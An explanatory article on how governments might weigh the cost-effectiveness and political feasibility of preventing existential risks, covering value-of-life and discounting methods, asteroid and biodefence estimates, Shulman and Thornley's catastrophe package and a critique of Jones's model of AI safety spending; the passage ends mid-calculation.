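# Cost-effectiveness and political feasibility of preventing existential risks from advanced technology

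## What has to be weighed before a government pays to prevent an extinction risk?

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A large enough asteroid would pose one, but most concern today is about technologies: nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens and advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Governments can lower some of these risks by stockpiling protective equipment, tightening laboratory safety, negotiating arms treaties, funding research or restricting a technology outright. These measures use up money, growth or political goodwill that people also want for other purposes, so a government has to decide how much prevention is worthwhile and how much voters and allies will accept.

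### Extinction, and disasters that humanity survives

In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) sorted risks by how many people they threaten and how badly each person would fare. A disaster is "endurable" if its victims can recover or find ways to cope, and "terminal" if it kills or permanently cripples them. Existential risks are both global and terminal. A world war fought with conventional weapons would be endurable, as would a Nazi-style regime that collapsed after a decade. Bostrom calls both extremely horrible, but humanity could eventually recover from them.

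Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, gives two reasons for not simply talking about extinction. First, humanity will eventually die out whatever anyone does, if only because the universe will run down, so only premature extinction can be the concern. Second, some outcomes look about as bad as extinction even though people survive them. A nuclear war could leave a small population at subsistence level that never rebuilds an advanced civilization. A totalitarian regime with the right technology could take permanent control of the world. Extreme climate change could permanently reduce the number of people the Earth can feed.

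A global catastrophe, as distinct from an existential one, is an event that kills a large part of humanity, whether or not the survivors recover. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, set the threshold at 5 billion deaths. The two kinds of catastrophe can differ greatly in probability. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher whose estimates they use, puts the chance of a full-scale nuclear war in the next hundred years at about 5%, and the chance that nuclear war destroys humanity's long-term potential at about 1 in 1,000. On his figures, roughly 49 out of 50 such wars would leave survivors whose descendants recover, though perhaps only after many millennia.

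Lawmakers use the terms differently. A US statute published by GovInfo limits "existential risk" to outcomes that would result in human extinction, which excludes permanent dictatorship and survivors in a stunted civilization. ProPublica's summary of a Senate bill, *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (2022), defines "global catastrophic risk" very broadly, covering events that would significantly harm or set back civilization at the global scale, with no minimum number of deaths.

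### Effectiveness, economic cost and political cost

Any proposal to reduce an extinction risk involves three quantities, and people who disagree about a proposal often disagree about only one of them.

Effectiveness is how far a measure lowers the probability of catastrophe, in percentage points over a stated period. If a measure lowered the chance of a global catastrophe in the next ten years from 2% to 1.9%, its effectiveness would be 0.1 percentage points over a decade. The unit matters because an advocate could truthfully describe the same change as a 5% cut in risk, which sounds much larger.

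Shulman and Thornley claim that a package of nuclear, biological and AI measures would reduce the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points over a decade. They ask the reader to imagine an enormous number of worlds like ours in 2025 that differ only in the things we are unsure about, with each possibility appearing as often as the evidence suggests it is likely. They say the package would prevent a global catastrophe within ten years in at least one of every thousand of these worlds. This figure is a judgement. They call it a low bar, but concede that a full defence would take more space than they have.

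The economic cost of a measure is the money spent on it plus the output, growth or new products that people give up because of it. These losses are easy to overlook because they don't appear in a budget. A ban may cost the government almost nothing to impose and still have the highest economic cost of any option. Shulman and Thornley point out that very cautious regulation of technology could deprive people of consumer goods and of cures that would have lengthened their lives.

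Political cost is the votes, allies, funding or standing that decision-makers lose by adopting the measure. It need not follow the economic cost, and a measure that saves money can still have a high political cost. Silva (2019), in *The Two-Dimensional Analysis of Feasibility*, discusses health reform in the United States. Silva argues that Britain and Switzerland already have better and cheaper systems, and that America has the resources for a similar reform but is held back by its political culture and the vested interests of some voters, politicians and pressure groups. A legislator who backed reform against the wishes of constituents, donors and party leaders would quite likely lose the next election.

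By contrast, Social Security, the US public pension system, is among the largest items in the federal budget, and politicians who cut it risk losing votes. Shulman and Thornley list cuts to Social Security and medical care among the burdens of a safety policy so ambitious that a government adopting it would lose the support of most of its citizens.

### Cost-benefit analysis

Cost-benefit analysis is the standard official method for comparing a measure's effectiveness with its economic cost. Analysts express the measure's costs and benefits in money, then divide total benefits by total costs. The measure passes if this benefit-cost ratio is above 1.

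Putting a money value on not dying is the awkward step. Economists estimate willingness to pay, the most that someone would give up for a small cut in the risk of death, often about 1 in 10,000 over a year, rather than the price of a particular person's life. Sometimes they ask people directly. They also look at how much people spend on bicycle helmets and smoke alarms, or how much extra pay they demand to service nuclear reactors or fly new planes.

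Say that 10,000 people each face a 1-in-10,000 risk of dying this year, and that each would pay $1,000 to be rid of it. On average one of them would have died. Together they would pay 10,000 × $1,000 = $10 million to prevent that one expected death. This sum is the value of a statistical life. Dividing one person's payment by the change in that person's risk gives the same answer:

$1,000 ÷ 0.0001 = $10,000,000

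US agencies use similar figures. The life is called "statistical" because nobody knows which of the 10,000 people would have died. The figure doesn't mean that anyone would accept certain death for $10 million.

If the measure that removes the risk costs $4 million, its benefit-cost ratio is 2.5 and it passes. If it costs $20 million, the ratio is 0.5 and it fails, even though it would save a life, because the people at risk would rather keep the extra money than spend it this way. The defence of this result, which some readers will find callous, is that the people at risk set the valuation themselves and that the same $20 million would save more lives if spent on a cheaper way of saving them.

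Analysts reduce the value of future costs and benefits by a yearly percentage, the discount rate, because money not spent today could earn a return elsewhere and because people generally prefer to have good things sooner. A benefit B that arrives in t years, at a yearly rate r, has a present value of B ÷ (1 + r)^t. A life valued at $10 million and saved ten years from now is therefore worth about $7.4 million today at 3% and about $5.1 million at 7%, both rates that US regulators have used. A measure that saves that life and costs $6 million now would pass a cost-benefit test at 3% but fail at 7%. If the life is saved a hundred years from now, its present value is about $520,000 at 3% and less than $12,000 at 7%.

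Shulman and Thornley argue that because the method starts from what citizens would pay, policies that follow it tend not to require much more of people than is in their own interest. They take this as a reason to expect voters to tolerate such policies. This is reasonable on average, but the benefit-cost ratio adds everyone together. A measure with a ratio of 5 may still put its whole cost on one well-organized industry, and the ratio leaves out the political opposition that follows.

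### What governments could be brought to do

People usually discuss the politics of such spending in terms of what is "politically feasible". Majone (1975), in *On the notion of political feasibility*, complained that analysts could spell out economic or technical feasibility by pointing to the relevant constraints, but used "political feasibility" much more loosely. Gilabert and Lawford-Smith (2012), in *Political Feasibility*, set out to analyse the term properly. They start from the rough idea that a state of affairs is feasible if we could bring it about, and turn this into two tests, which Hamlin (2017) quotes in full in *Feasibility Four Ways*.

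One test separates the possible from the impossible. An outcome fails it if a "hard constraint" stands in the way, such as logic or a law of nature. The other test ranks possible outcomes by how probable success is, given that the agent tries. "Soft constraints" lower that probability without bringing it to zero: an entrenched economic system, existing institutions, religion and culture. In a later paper Lawford-Smith, in *Understanding Political Feasibility*, puts the ranking into a formula:

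feasibility of outcome O = P(O | A)

Here A is the available action that makes O most likely. Universal nuclear disarmament passes the first test because it breaks no law of nature. Lawford-Smith includes its score on the second test among the questions on which we can make only "more or less educated guesses".

People who dismiss a proposal as infeasible often confuse unlikely with impossible. An impossible outcome deserves no effort, but, as Lawford-Smith says, an unlikely one may deserve a lot if success would be good enough. This distinction matters when human survival is at stake. It is harder to decide how much chance of adoption to give up for a stronger measure.

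The condition "given that the agent tries" matters because without it a minister could refuse to act and then claim that the refusal made action infeasible. Lawford-Smith therefore excludes the agent's own reluctance but counts everyone else's, so the same bill can be more feasible for one person than for another. A US senator who wants to help pass a bill only has to vote for it, as Silva notes, and the risk of losing her seat does not make her less able to do so. But her fear of losing it makes the bill less feasible for a campaigner outside the Senate.

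Political feasibility is how likely governments are to adopt a measure and keep it in force if its supporters try. The definition includes keeping the measure in force because Lawford-Smith requires an action to produce its result in a more or less stable way, and Shulman and Thornley call a policy "democratically unacceptable" if no democratic government could adopt and maintain it.

That likelihood changes over time. Silva's example is same-sex marriage in the United States, which 12.6% of Americans supported in 1988 and 54.9% in 2014. The Supreme Court legalized it nationwide in 2015. Support had grown as younger, more tolerant generations replaced older ones and many people changed their minds. A campaigner in 1988 could rightly have judged the reform very unlikely, but not impossible. Legislators can also make use of time by passing a law that takes effect years later, when the people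 who would resist it have had time to adjust or are no longer around. In 2017 the French government announced a ban on selling petrol and diesel cars by 2040. Silva thinks that such a ban would probably have failed if France had imposed it at once. Silva also concedes that nobody can judge feasibility five hundred years ahead.

One objection to this approach, from the philosopher David Wiens, is that money, motivation and institutional capacity are finite, so two reforms may each be feasible alone but not together. Silva would rather assess each reform by itself first and consider combinations afterwards. That seems fine for a philosopher considering one reform, but a government with nuclear, biological and AI proposals and limited goodwill faces Wiens's problem almost immediately. *Political Feasibility* (2025) raises a more basic doubt about the usual concept of feasibility, which requires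 political scientists to forecast whether a plan will bring about a particular future. That is a very heavy burden, and precise percentages for the adoption of a treaty deserve suspicion. But anyone who chooses between two proposals makes some such forecast anyway, and it is easier to judge which has the better chance than to put a number on either.

### Why extinction risks are harder to weigh than ordinary ones

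Cost-benefit analysis developed around hazards like road accidents. People die on the roads every year, so a transport ministry can count deaths on a stretch of motorway before and after installing a barrier.

Nobody can estimate the probability of extinction from past frequency because, as Shulman and Thornley point out, no event has ever killed even 5 billion people. They rely instead on near misses such as the Cuban Missile Crisis, statistical extrapolation from smaller disasters, and trends in technology. The resulting probabilities are judgements based on the evidence available at the time. Bostrom gives the example of the first atomic test, which some people feared would ignite the atmosphere. We now know that this was physically impossible, but he still counts it as an existential risk of its day because the people who had to decide could use only what they knew.

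If the risk estimate is a judgement, a measure's effectiveness is the difference between two judgements, the risk with the measure and the risk without it. The uncertainty in those judgements can be much larger than the difference. Shulman and Thornley cite one estimate of the risk that a crisis like the Cuban Missile Crisis leads to a US–Russian nuclear war, which runs from 0.02% to 0.5% a year, a factor of 25. They argue that a case for action often requires only that the risk is above some low value, not an exact figure. This reasoning works for measures that pass by a wide margin but gives little help with borderline ones.

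Societies learned to handle floods, epidemics and car crashes by suffering them and adjusting afterwards. Bostrom argues that this approach is unworkable for existential risks, because there is no second attempt after a failure. Somebody therefore has to pay for safeguards before any disaster has shown the need for them. Milder versions of a danger give some help, since we can learn something about large asteroid impacts from small ones, but Bostrom adds that most of the serious existential risks have no precedent.

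Finally, the victims would include people who are not yet born. Purchases and surveys cannot measure their willingness to pay, so it can enter the calculation only through what living people would pay on their behalf. Discounting further reduces the weight given to their deaths. At 3% a year, a death five hundred years from now counts for less than one two-millionth of a death today. Philosophers disagree about how bad it would be if future generations never existed. Greaves explains that early extinction is naturally an enormous loss if the value of the future is the sum of the welfare of everyone who ever lives. The loss is less clear on theories that judge outcomes by how they affect particular people, and theories that put reducing suffering far above increasing happiness may not count early extinction as bad at all.

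Longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a central moral priority, usually gives great weight to people not yet born. Shulman and Thornley want governments to do much more about these risks, but they advise against basing policy on that weight. If the loss of future generations is overwhelmingly bad, they argue, it justifies extreme sacrifices by the living for minuscule reductions in risk, which no electorate would accept. They would rather base the public case on the billions of people already alive whom a global catastrophe would kill.

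## What is a small reduction in the risk of extinction worth?

Researchers have published estimates of what a small reduction in extinction risk is worth since at least 2004, and their results differ by factors of thousands. Most of the difference comes from whether they count future generations and how much they assume a given amount of spending would reduce the risk.

### Posner's particle accelerator

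In 2000 Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York State started up a collider that smashes heavy atomic nuclei together. Some people worried that it might produce "strangelets", hypothetical particles that could convert the matter around them into more strangelets until the Earth had shrunk to a ball about 100 metres across. Most experts thought this extremely unlikely. Richard Posner, a US appeals judge and law professor, made it one of four test cases in his book *Catastrophe* (2004), where he argued that ordinary cost-benefit analysis can handle even the end of the world. Parson (2007), in *The Big One*, examined the calculations in a long and rather exasperated review.

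Leaving the risk aside, Posner put the collider's benefits at $250 million a year for ten years and its cost at $1.7 billion in present value. At a discount rate of 3%, that leaves a net gain of about $400 million. He then priced the catastrophe. Six billion people would die, and he doubled the number to allow for people who would never be born. At $50,000 a life, the loss is $600 trillion. He took the yearly probability to be 1 in 10 million:

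$600 trillion ÷ 10,000,000 = $60 million a year

Over ten years, at the same discount rate, the risk costs about $500 million, which lowers the project's value from $400 million to -$100 million.

Parson objects that a defensible change to almost any of these numbers reverses the conclusion. Two teams of physicists had estimated upper limits on the risk, partly from the Moon's survival of cosmic rays throughout its existence. The team at CERN, the European physics laboratory, put the limit at 1 in 500 million a year. At that probability, the risk costs only $10 million and the collider easily passes the cost-benefit test. The Brookhaven team's main figure was 1 in 500,000 (Posner had worked from a draft that gave 1 in 5 million), which raises the cost to about $10 billion, several times the price of the collider. All of these figures are upper limits, and a best guess would be lower. When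 a writer for The Harvard Crimson asked Harvard's experimental physicists whether Posner's calculations were on target, they unanimously said no.

The $50,000 value per life is even harder to defend. Posner accepted the usual value of a few million dollars for a statistical life, but cut it about a hundredfold for any risk below one in a million. Parson finds none of his reasons persuasive. People already pay less to avoid smaller risks, in proportion to the risk, and Posner's cut comes on top of that. Posner priced the impact of a two-kilometre asteroid, which is likely enough that the cut doesn't apply, at 1.5 billion deaths times $2 million, or $3 quadrillion. He priced the death of everyone, including future people, at $600 trillion, so he valued the loss of all humanity at a fifth of what he assigned to the loss of a quarter of it. With a conventional value of life, the strangelet catastrophe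 would cost 40 to 100 times as much, and even at CERN's very low limit on the risk, the expected loss would roughly cancel the collider's net gain.

Posner also proposed a shortcut for risks whose probability is unknown. He divided yearly spending on a risk by the loss it threatens, and treated the result as the probability that would justify the spending. The United States was spending about $4 million a year on asteroids, which would be reasonable for a $3 quadrillion loss if the yearly chance of a two-kilometre impact were about 1 in 800 million. The scientific estimate was about 1 in 250,000, so Posner concluded that the country should spend more. Parson agrees with him about asteroids but rejects the method because it ignores what extra money would achieve, and spending nothing is right if nothing can lower the risk.

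### Asteroid defence, with and without future generations

Matheny (2007), in *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction*, estimated what a $20 billion system for finding and deflecting asteroids would achieve. An asteroid large enough to cause human extinction has roughly a one-in-a-million chance of hitting the Earth in a century, and he assumed that the system would halve that chance.

The answer then depends on how many years of life extinction would destroy. Matheny supposed that humanity would otherwise last another 1.6 million years with 10 billion people alive at any time, or 16 quadrillion life-years in total. A one-in-two-million chance of saving them saves 8 billion life-years in expectation, at a cost of $2.50 each. If humanity were going to die out in a thousand years anyway, the cost would be $4,000 per life-year.

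The system looks much less cost-effective if only people now alive are counted. *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* (Lewis, 2018) estimates that they would lose about 247 billion life-years, based on 7.6 billion people with an average of 32.5 years left. A one-in-two-million chance of preventing that loss is worth about 124,000 life-years. At Matheny's $20 billion, each life-year costs roughly $160,000, about 65,000 times his headline figure, and more if the asteroid comes late in the century, when most of these people will already have died. Governments commonly value a life-year at somewhat more than $100,000, so on this basis it is doubtful that the system is worth its cost.

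But smaller asteroids hit the Earth far more often, and one or two kilometres is enough to do enormous damage. Newberry (2021), in *How cost-effective are efforts to detect near-Earth-objects?*, looked at what astronomers have actually spent on searching for them, about $600 million. Before the search, the chance that an asteroid between 1 and 10 kilometres wide would hit within a century stood at about 1 in 5,000. Such an impact might kill a quarter of humanity, or 1.9 billion people. Newberry assumed a one-in-twenty chance that early warning would let people avert the deaths:

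$600 million ÷ (1/5,000 × 1/20 × 1.9 billion) ≈ $31,600 per life saved

This figure excludes extinction and future generations, and it is still a small fraction of what US agencies will pay to save a life. The one-in-twenty estimate is a placeholder, since nobody has averted an impact, but the search would have been worth the money even if that estimate were a hundred times too high.

The search found most of the large asteroids and no sign of a coming impact, which lowered the estimated risk to about 1 in 120,000 per century. Newberry thinks that finishing the search might cost $1.2 billion, or $75,000 per life saved. This estimate leaves out the one-in-twenty factor, so it assumes that finding an asteroid is enough to stop it. Including the factor raises the cost to about $1.5 million per life saved. That still passes, but by much less, as one would expect now that astronomers have done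 the easy part of the search.

Lewis also estimated the cost-effectiveness of reducing the risk of extinction from any cause, again counting only people now alive. He assumed a 1% risk over the century, ten thousand times the asteroid risk, and that spending $1 billion a year would reduce it to 0.99%. Allowing for uncertainty in the inputs, he got an average cost of $9,200 per life-year, with a range of $1,500 to $26,000. That is worse value than the best global health charities offer, but better than much health spending in rich countries. So even someone who rejects any duty to bring future people into existence could think prevention worth paying for, provided that the risk is closer to 1% than to one in a million.

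The weak point is the assumption about how much the $1 billion would reduce the risk, which Lewis took from a study of biological risks. A commenter on Lewis's post described a similar model in which £5 billion reduced the risk by one percentage point, at about £2 per year of healthy life, but conceded that the true cost was probably at least ten to a hundred times higher.

### What it costs to remove 0.01 points of risk

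AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-run effects of AI, published Michael Wulfsohn's *Costs of extinction risk mitigation* (2016), which estimated that lowering the probability of human extinction by 0.01 percentage points would cost between $1.1 billion and $3.5 trillion a year. Wulfsohn was interested in AI but had no cost data for it, so he used asteroids and climate change as stand-ins.

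| Measure | Yearly cost, 2015–2100 | Assumed cut in extinction risk (percentage points) | Yearly cost per 0.01 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and deflecting asteroids | $250 million | 0.000043 | $58.1 billion |
| Cutting greenhouse gas emissions | $1.2–3.1 trillion | 0.0088 | $1.3–3.5 trillion |
| Geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate) | $1–10 billion | 0.0088 | $1.1–11.4 billion |

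Both ends of the range come from climate change measures, with the same assumed cut in risk. Emission cuts cost hundreds of times more than geoengineering, and AI Impacts counted their whole cost as the cost of preventing extinction. Governments would make those cuts mainly to avoid milder and much likelier harms, so only a small fraction of the cost belongs in this calculation. Geoengineering looks cheap partly because the table leaves out the dangers it would bring. The range therefore reflects differences between the measures and how their costs were counted, rather than uncertainty about the price of any single measure.

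The 0.01-point reduction in the asteroid row is impossible, because on these figures the entire extinction risk from asteroids up to 2100 is less than 0.0001 points. Wulfsohn calls the scaled cost hypothetical. He also warns that the cost of reducing one source of risk may be a poor guide to the cost of reducing another. He adds that some protection costs society nothing, since nuclear disarmament would save money, and that an agreement not to race towards advanced AI might also be cheap. The range of costs is so wide that it gives almost no guidance to anyone budgeting for AI safety.

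### Shulman and Thornley's calculation

Shulman and Thornley start from a list of specific measures. The biological ones include better protective equipment, prototype vaccines, safer laboratories and a network to monitor wastewater for new pathogens. The nuclear ones include taking American missiles off hair-trigger alert and improving international inspections. For AI, they want the government to fund research on making powerful systems do what their developers intend, understanding how these systems work internally, and designing rules and institutions to govern them.

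They price the package over ten years as follows:

- $176.4 billion for biodefence, twice the Biden administration's five-year request of $88.2 billion
- $122.4 billion to build the wastewater network and run it for a decade
- $0.8 billion for the body that implements the Biological Weapons Convention
- up to $10 billion for the nuclear measures
- up to $10 billion for AI

The total is $319.6 billion, which they round up to "less than $400 billion". About 94% of it goes to biology.

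The benefits follow from their claimed cut of 0.1 percentage points over the decade. A global catastrophe would kill at least 5 billion of fewer than 9 billion people, so if everyone is equally exposed, each American's chance of dying in it is at least 5/9. The rest is multiplication, with a little rounding:

0.1 points × 5/9 ≈ 0.055 points off each American's risk of death

0.055% × 330 million Americans = 181,500 expected lives saved

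181,500 × $7 million = $1.27 trillion

$1.27 trillion ÷ 1.07^10 = $646 billion

The $7 million is the bottom of the range that the US Department of Transportation used for 2021. The last line discounts ten years of benefits at 7%, the higher of the two standard rates, as if the government paid the whole cost on the first day and received the whole benefit on the last day. The discounted benefit of $646 billion still exceeds the $400 billion cost, with a benefit-cost ratio of 1.6.

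The other inputs are also cautious. Shulman and Thornley leave out foreign lives, although on their assumptions a 0.1-percentage-point cut in the risk would save 5 million people worldwide in expectation. They also leave out future generations, except for children born in the next few years. About 80% of the American life-years saved would go to people already alive in 2025. Those life-years are worth about $517 billion, so the package passes a cost-benefit test on them alone, with a benefit-cost ratio of 1.3.

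Less cautious inputs give much higher ratios. Shulman and Thornley think 0.5 points is a better estimate of the effect than 0.1, which puts the ratio above 5. Also using the Department of Transportation's main 2021 value of $11.8 million a life and a 3% discount rate raises the benefits to about $8 trillion and the ratio to more than 20.

The margin is much smaller if the benefits are valued per year of life in full health, as health economists often do, instead of per life. At $100,000 a year, Shulman and Thornley estimate a benefit of $412 billion, so the package barely passes. American researchers often use an older threshold of $50,000, which would halve the benefit and make the package fail. Shulman and Thornley argue that this threshold has no principled basis and has not kept up with inflation, and that many of the individual measures would still pass at $50,000.

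### How effective the package has to be

Since the 0.1-point cut is a judgement and not a measurement, it helps to know how small the cut could be before the package failed. At $646 billion per 0.1 points, a $400 billion package breaks even at:

0.1 × 400 ÷ 646 ≈ 0.06 points

In Shulman and Thornley's terms, the package would have to prevent a catastrophe in about one of every 1,600 possible worlds to justify its cost, and they claim it would do so in one of every 1,000. On their cautious inputs, the package would not justify its cost if they had overestimated its effect by a factor of two.

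Whether a reduction of 0.06 percentage points is plausible depends on how much risk there is to remove. Combining Toby Ord's estimates for the next hundred years (10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for nuclear war), Shulman and Thornley get 17% for the century and, if the risk is spread evenly, 1.85% for the decade. That would give the average American about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident. The benefit calculation uses only the size of the reduction, but the total risk determines what share of it the package has to remove. If the total is 1.85%, the package would break even by removing about one thirtieth of it. The preferred estimate of 0.5 points means removing more than a quarter of it within ten years, which seems a great deal to expect from a list that is mostly biodefence. If the total were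 only 0.06%, the package would have to eliminate the risk entirely to break even.

Ord's estimates date from 2020, and the AI estimates cited alongside them date from 2021 and 2022, so they don't reflect AI systems released since then. Newer evidence could raise or lower them, and some researchers doubt that anyone can usefully estimate such risks.

The case for the biological measures depends least on these numbers. Shulman and Thornley point out that pandemics as bad as COVID-19 have occurred about once a century, and that one estimate puts the cost of COVID-19 to the United States at $16 trillion. Lowering the yearly chance of another such pandemic from 1% to 0.8% would be worth $32 billion a year, slightly more than the biological measures cost. That 20% reduction is also a judgement, but it concerns a kind of event that has happened before. If it is right, the biological measures, which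 make up 94% of the package, are worth their cost even if they do nothing to prevent extinction.

The AI part can't fall back on past cases, but it costs far less. At $10 billion, it breaks even at:

0.1 × 10 ÷ 646 ≈ 0.0015 points

That is a reduction of about 1 in 65,000. If Ord's 10% estimate is right and the risk is spread evenly over the century, the risk from AI this decade is about 1%, and the research would have to remove about 1/700 of that risk. If Ord's estimate is a hundred times too high, the research would have to remove about 1/7, which would be much harder. Shulman and Thornley give no separate estimate for this part of the package. Its benefit depends on whether the research finds something useful and whether companies then adopt it. The economist Charles Jones has since modelled AI safety spending separately.

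A threshold this low is easy to meet if the money helps at all. Equally, a very small harmful effect would make the spending a bad investment, and Shulman and Thornley acknowledge that experts disagree about the likely effects of some of the nuclear measures. The low threshold applies only to research funding. A measure that slowed AI development would also reduce the country's growth and deprive it of new products, and could easily need an effect hundreds of times larger to break even.

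### The official values in 2026

Shulman and Thornley used the official discount rates and values of life available when they were writing, and both have since been disputed or changed. The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) tells agencies how to analyse regulations in Circular A-4. Under the 2003 version, agencies report results at discount rates of 3% and 7%. In November 2023 OMB replaced it with a version that dropped the 7% rate and set a default of 2%, with lower rates for the distant future. President Trump then ordered OMB to restore the 2003 version, which it did in February 2025, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*. As of 2026, agencies are again using 3% and 7%.

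Critics quoted in EDGI's *Changes to EPA’s COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy* argue that federal law requires peer review of such guidance, and nearly ten months after Trump's order OMB had not asked for any. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) still used 2% as the default in one of its tools and was telling staff to enter the restored rates by hand.

In March OMB (2026) published a different set of discount rates for Circular A-94, which covers federal programmes. The rate for ten-year projects is 1.6% after inflation. These rates would make the catastrophe package look better, but they are for leasing decisions and for comparing the costs of different ways to reach the same goal. OMB states that they do not apply to regulatory analysis or to benefit-cost analysis of public investment.

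Each agency sets its own value of a statistical life. The Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) now gives $14.2 million for analyses in 2025 prices, twice the figure in Shulman and Thornley's cautious case. The Consumer Product Safety Commission withdrew its 2024 guidance in February 2026, partly because it appeared to inflate benefits, and returned to its earlier method, according to a notice on GovInfo. In January the EPA announced that it would stop putting a money value on the health benefits of cleaner air while it looked for better techniques, according to Mondaq's *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math* (2026). Without a money value for the lives it saves, an agency can't compute a benefit-cost ratio for saving them.

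With the Department of Transportation's current value, the same 0.1-point cut and the same $400 billion cost, the results are:

| Value of a life | Discount rate | Value of a 0.1-point cut | Benefit-cost ratio | Break-even cut, whole package | Break-even cut, AI part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $7 million | 7% | $646 billion | 1.6 | 0.06 points | 0.0015 points |
| $14.2 million | 7% | $1.3 trillion | 3.3 | 0.03 points | 0.0008 points |
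| $14.2 million | 3% | $1.9 trillion | 4.8 | 0.02 points | 0.0005 points |
| $14.2 million | 2% (withdrawn) | $2.1 trillion | 5.3 | 0.02 points | 0.0005 points |

The ratios in the lower three rows are slightly too high, because the $400 billion is in older prices. For a ten-year programme, the choice of discount rate matters less than the choice of value for a life. Lowering the discount rate from 7% to 2% raises the benefit by about 60%, while raising the value of a life from $7 million to $14.2 million doubles it.

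## How much should be spent on making AI less dangerous?

Shulman and Thornley would spend up to $10 billion over ten years on AI safety research. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, arrives at sums hundreds of times larger. Neither estimate counts future generations. In an earlier paper, Jones asked whether faster growth is worth the danger. Here he assumes that companies will develop advanced AI anyway, and asks how much of its income a country should spend on lowering the chance that AI kills everyone.

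### The comparison with Covid-19

Covid-19 killed 1.3 million Americans, and Jones puts the mortality risk at roughly 0.3%. People cut back their economic activity to avoid that risk, which cost the United States nearly 4% of GDP. Many experts think the danger from AI over the next decade is at least as large, so Jones suggests giving up a similar share of GDP to reduce it could be worthwhile.

He gives the comparison limited weight. The pandemic was short, and nobody has shown that 4% was the right amount. His earlier paper with two colleagues found that Americans should have been willing to give up 28% of GDP to avoid a death rate of 0.44%. People also lowered the risk during the pandemic by giving up activity, which required no new ideas, whereas a safety budget lowers risk only if it funds something that works.

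A simpler calculation gives the most that would be worth spending, even on a programme that removed the whole risk. If a life is worth $10 million, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000). Spread over ten to twenty years, that is roughly 5–10% of income a year.

### The formula

Jones imagines a typical person who divides income between consumption and safety. At the end of a period, ten years in the main case, everyone either dies or lives on, and the chance of dying is lower if people have spent more on safety. The best share of income to spend, s, satisfies:

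s ÷ (1 − s) = elasticity × risk × value of remaining life

The elasticity is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The value of remaining life is a multiple of one year's consumption: $10 million ÷ $56,000 ≈ 180. For a lower bound, Jones takes an elasticity of 0.01 and a risk of 1%:

0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%

He concludes that spending at least 1.8% of GDP could be right. The elasticity seems modest, since doubling the budget would lower a 1% risk only to about 0.993%.

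In reality, the elasticity changes with the amount already spent, so for his main results Jones uses a curve instead of a fixed elasticity. He assumes that the risk is 1% if nobody spends anything and that spending can remove at most half of it. Spending one year's GDP would remove half of that removable risk, spending a second year's GDP would remove half of the removable risk that was left, and so on.

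### Jones's results

With these assumptions the best share is 15.8% of GDP, every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Jones then changes one assumption at a time:

| Case | Best share of GDP, per year | Risk left |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Starting risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Starting risk of 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Money can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9% | 0.93% |
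| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% | 0.57% |
| Life worth $5 million | 8.3% | 0.78% |
| Danger arrives in 5 years | 16.9% | 0.78% |
| Danger arrives in 20 years | 10.2% | 0.62% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% | 0.56% |

The best share to spend is lower than in the baseline if spending is less effective, because there is little point in it, and also if spending is much more effective, because less is needed.

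Jones also ran 10 million simulations with randomly chosen inputs. The risk ranged from 0 to 2%, the share of it that spending could remove from none to all, and the value of a life from $5 million to $15 million. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% of GDP in 65.1% of runs and zero in 33.1%, so fewer than 2% of runs fell in between. With risks of up to 10%, the average rose to 20.7% of GDP, and the best amount was zero in 12.8% of runs.

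### When the best amount is nothing

The first dollar does the most good in this model, so if it isn't worth spending, no amount is. Suppose a country spends a small share s of GDP every year for T years. A full year's GDP would remove a fraction E of the removable risk, so this spending removes roughly E × T × s of it. If removing all of it is worth W years of GDP, the gain is E × T × s × W. Jones's equation sets this gain against a cost of s, so the country should spend nothing if:

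E × T × W < 1

In the baseline, a 40-year-old American has thirty years left to live when the danger arrives. Jones values those years at $7.5 million, or about 120 years of consumption after discounting. If there is a 1% risk of losing them, and half of that risk can be removed, W is about 0.6. The left-hand side is then 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, well above 1.

The figure drops to 0.3 if the risk is 0.1% instead of 1%. It drops to 0.6 if money can remove only a tenth of the risk instead of half, or if spending a year's GDP would remove only a tenth of the removable part. Someone could therefore take the danger seriously and still oppose the spending because they doubt it would achieve much.

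### A problem with the cost

Jones's equation appears to include the benefit of all ten years of payments but the cost of only one. A country that pays s every year for T years pays T × s in total. With the full cost included, T cancels out and the condition for spending nothing becomes E × W < 1. In the baseline, E × W is 0.3, so the best amount to spend is zero.

Simple arithmetic shows the same problem. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs about 1.6 years of GDP. On Jones's own figures, removing all of the removable risk is worth 0.6 years of GDP, and this spending removes two thirds of it, a benefit worth only 0.4 years of GDP.

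Counting the full cost of a programme has the same effect as dividing the risk by the number of years the programme lasts. For a ten-year programme, Jones's results therefore apply to risks ten times higher than he states. He gives 8.3% of GDP as the right amount to spend on a 0.5% risk, but it is right for a 5% risk, and his 15.8% is right for a 10% risk. With his other baseline assumptions, spending is worthwhile only if the risk is above about 2.4%. None of his 10 million simulations assumed a risk above 2%, and in most of them the optimal spending would be zero. Jones's summary of the published chapter based on the paper still concludes that most scenarios justify spending at least 1% of GDP a year.

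This matters less to people who think the risk is high. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers, whose median estimate of the existential risk was 5% or 10% depending on how the question was worded. If the rest of the model is right, those estimates still justify spending 8–16% of GDP a year, but an estimate of 1% does not.

The lower bound needs the same correction. In dollars it is:

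0.01 × 1% × $10 million = $1,000 per person

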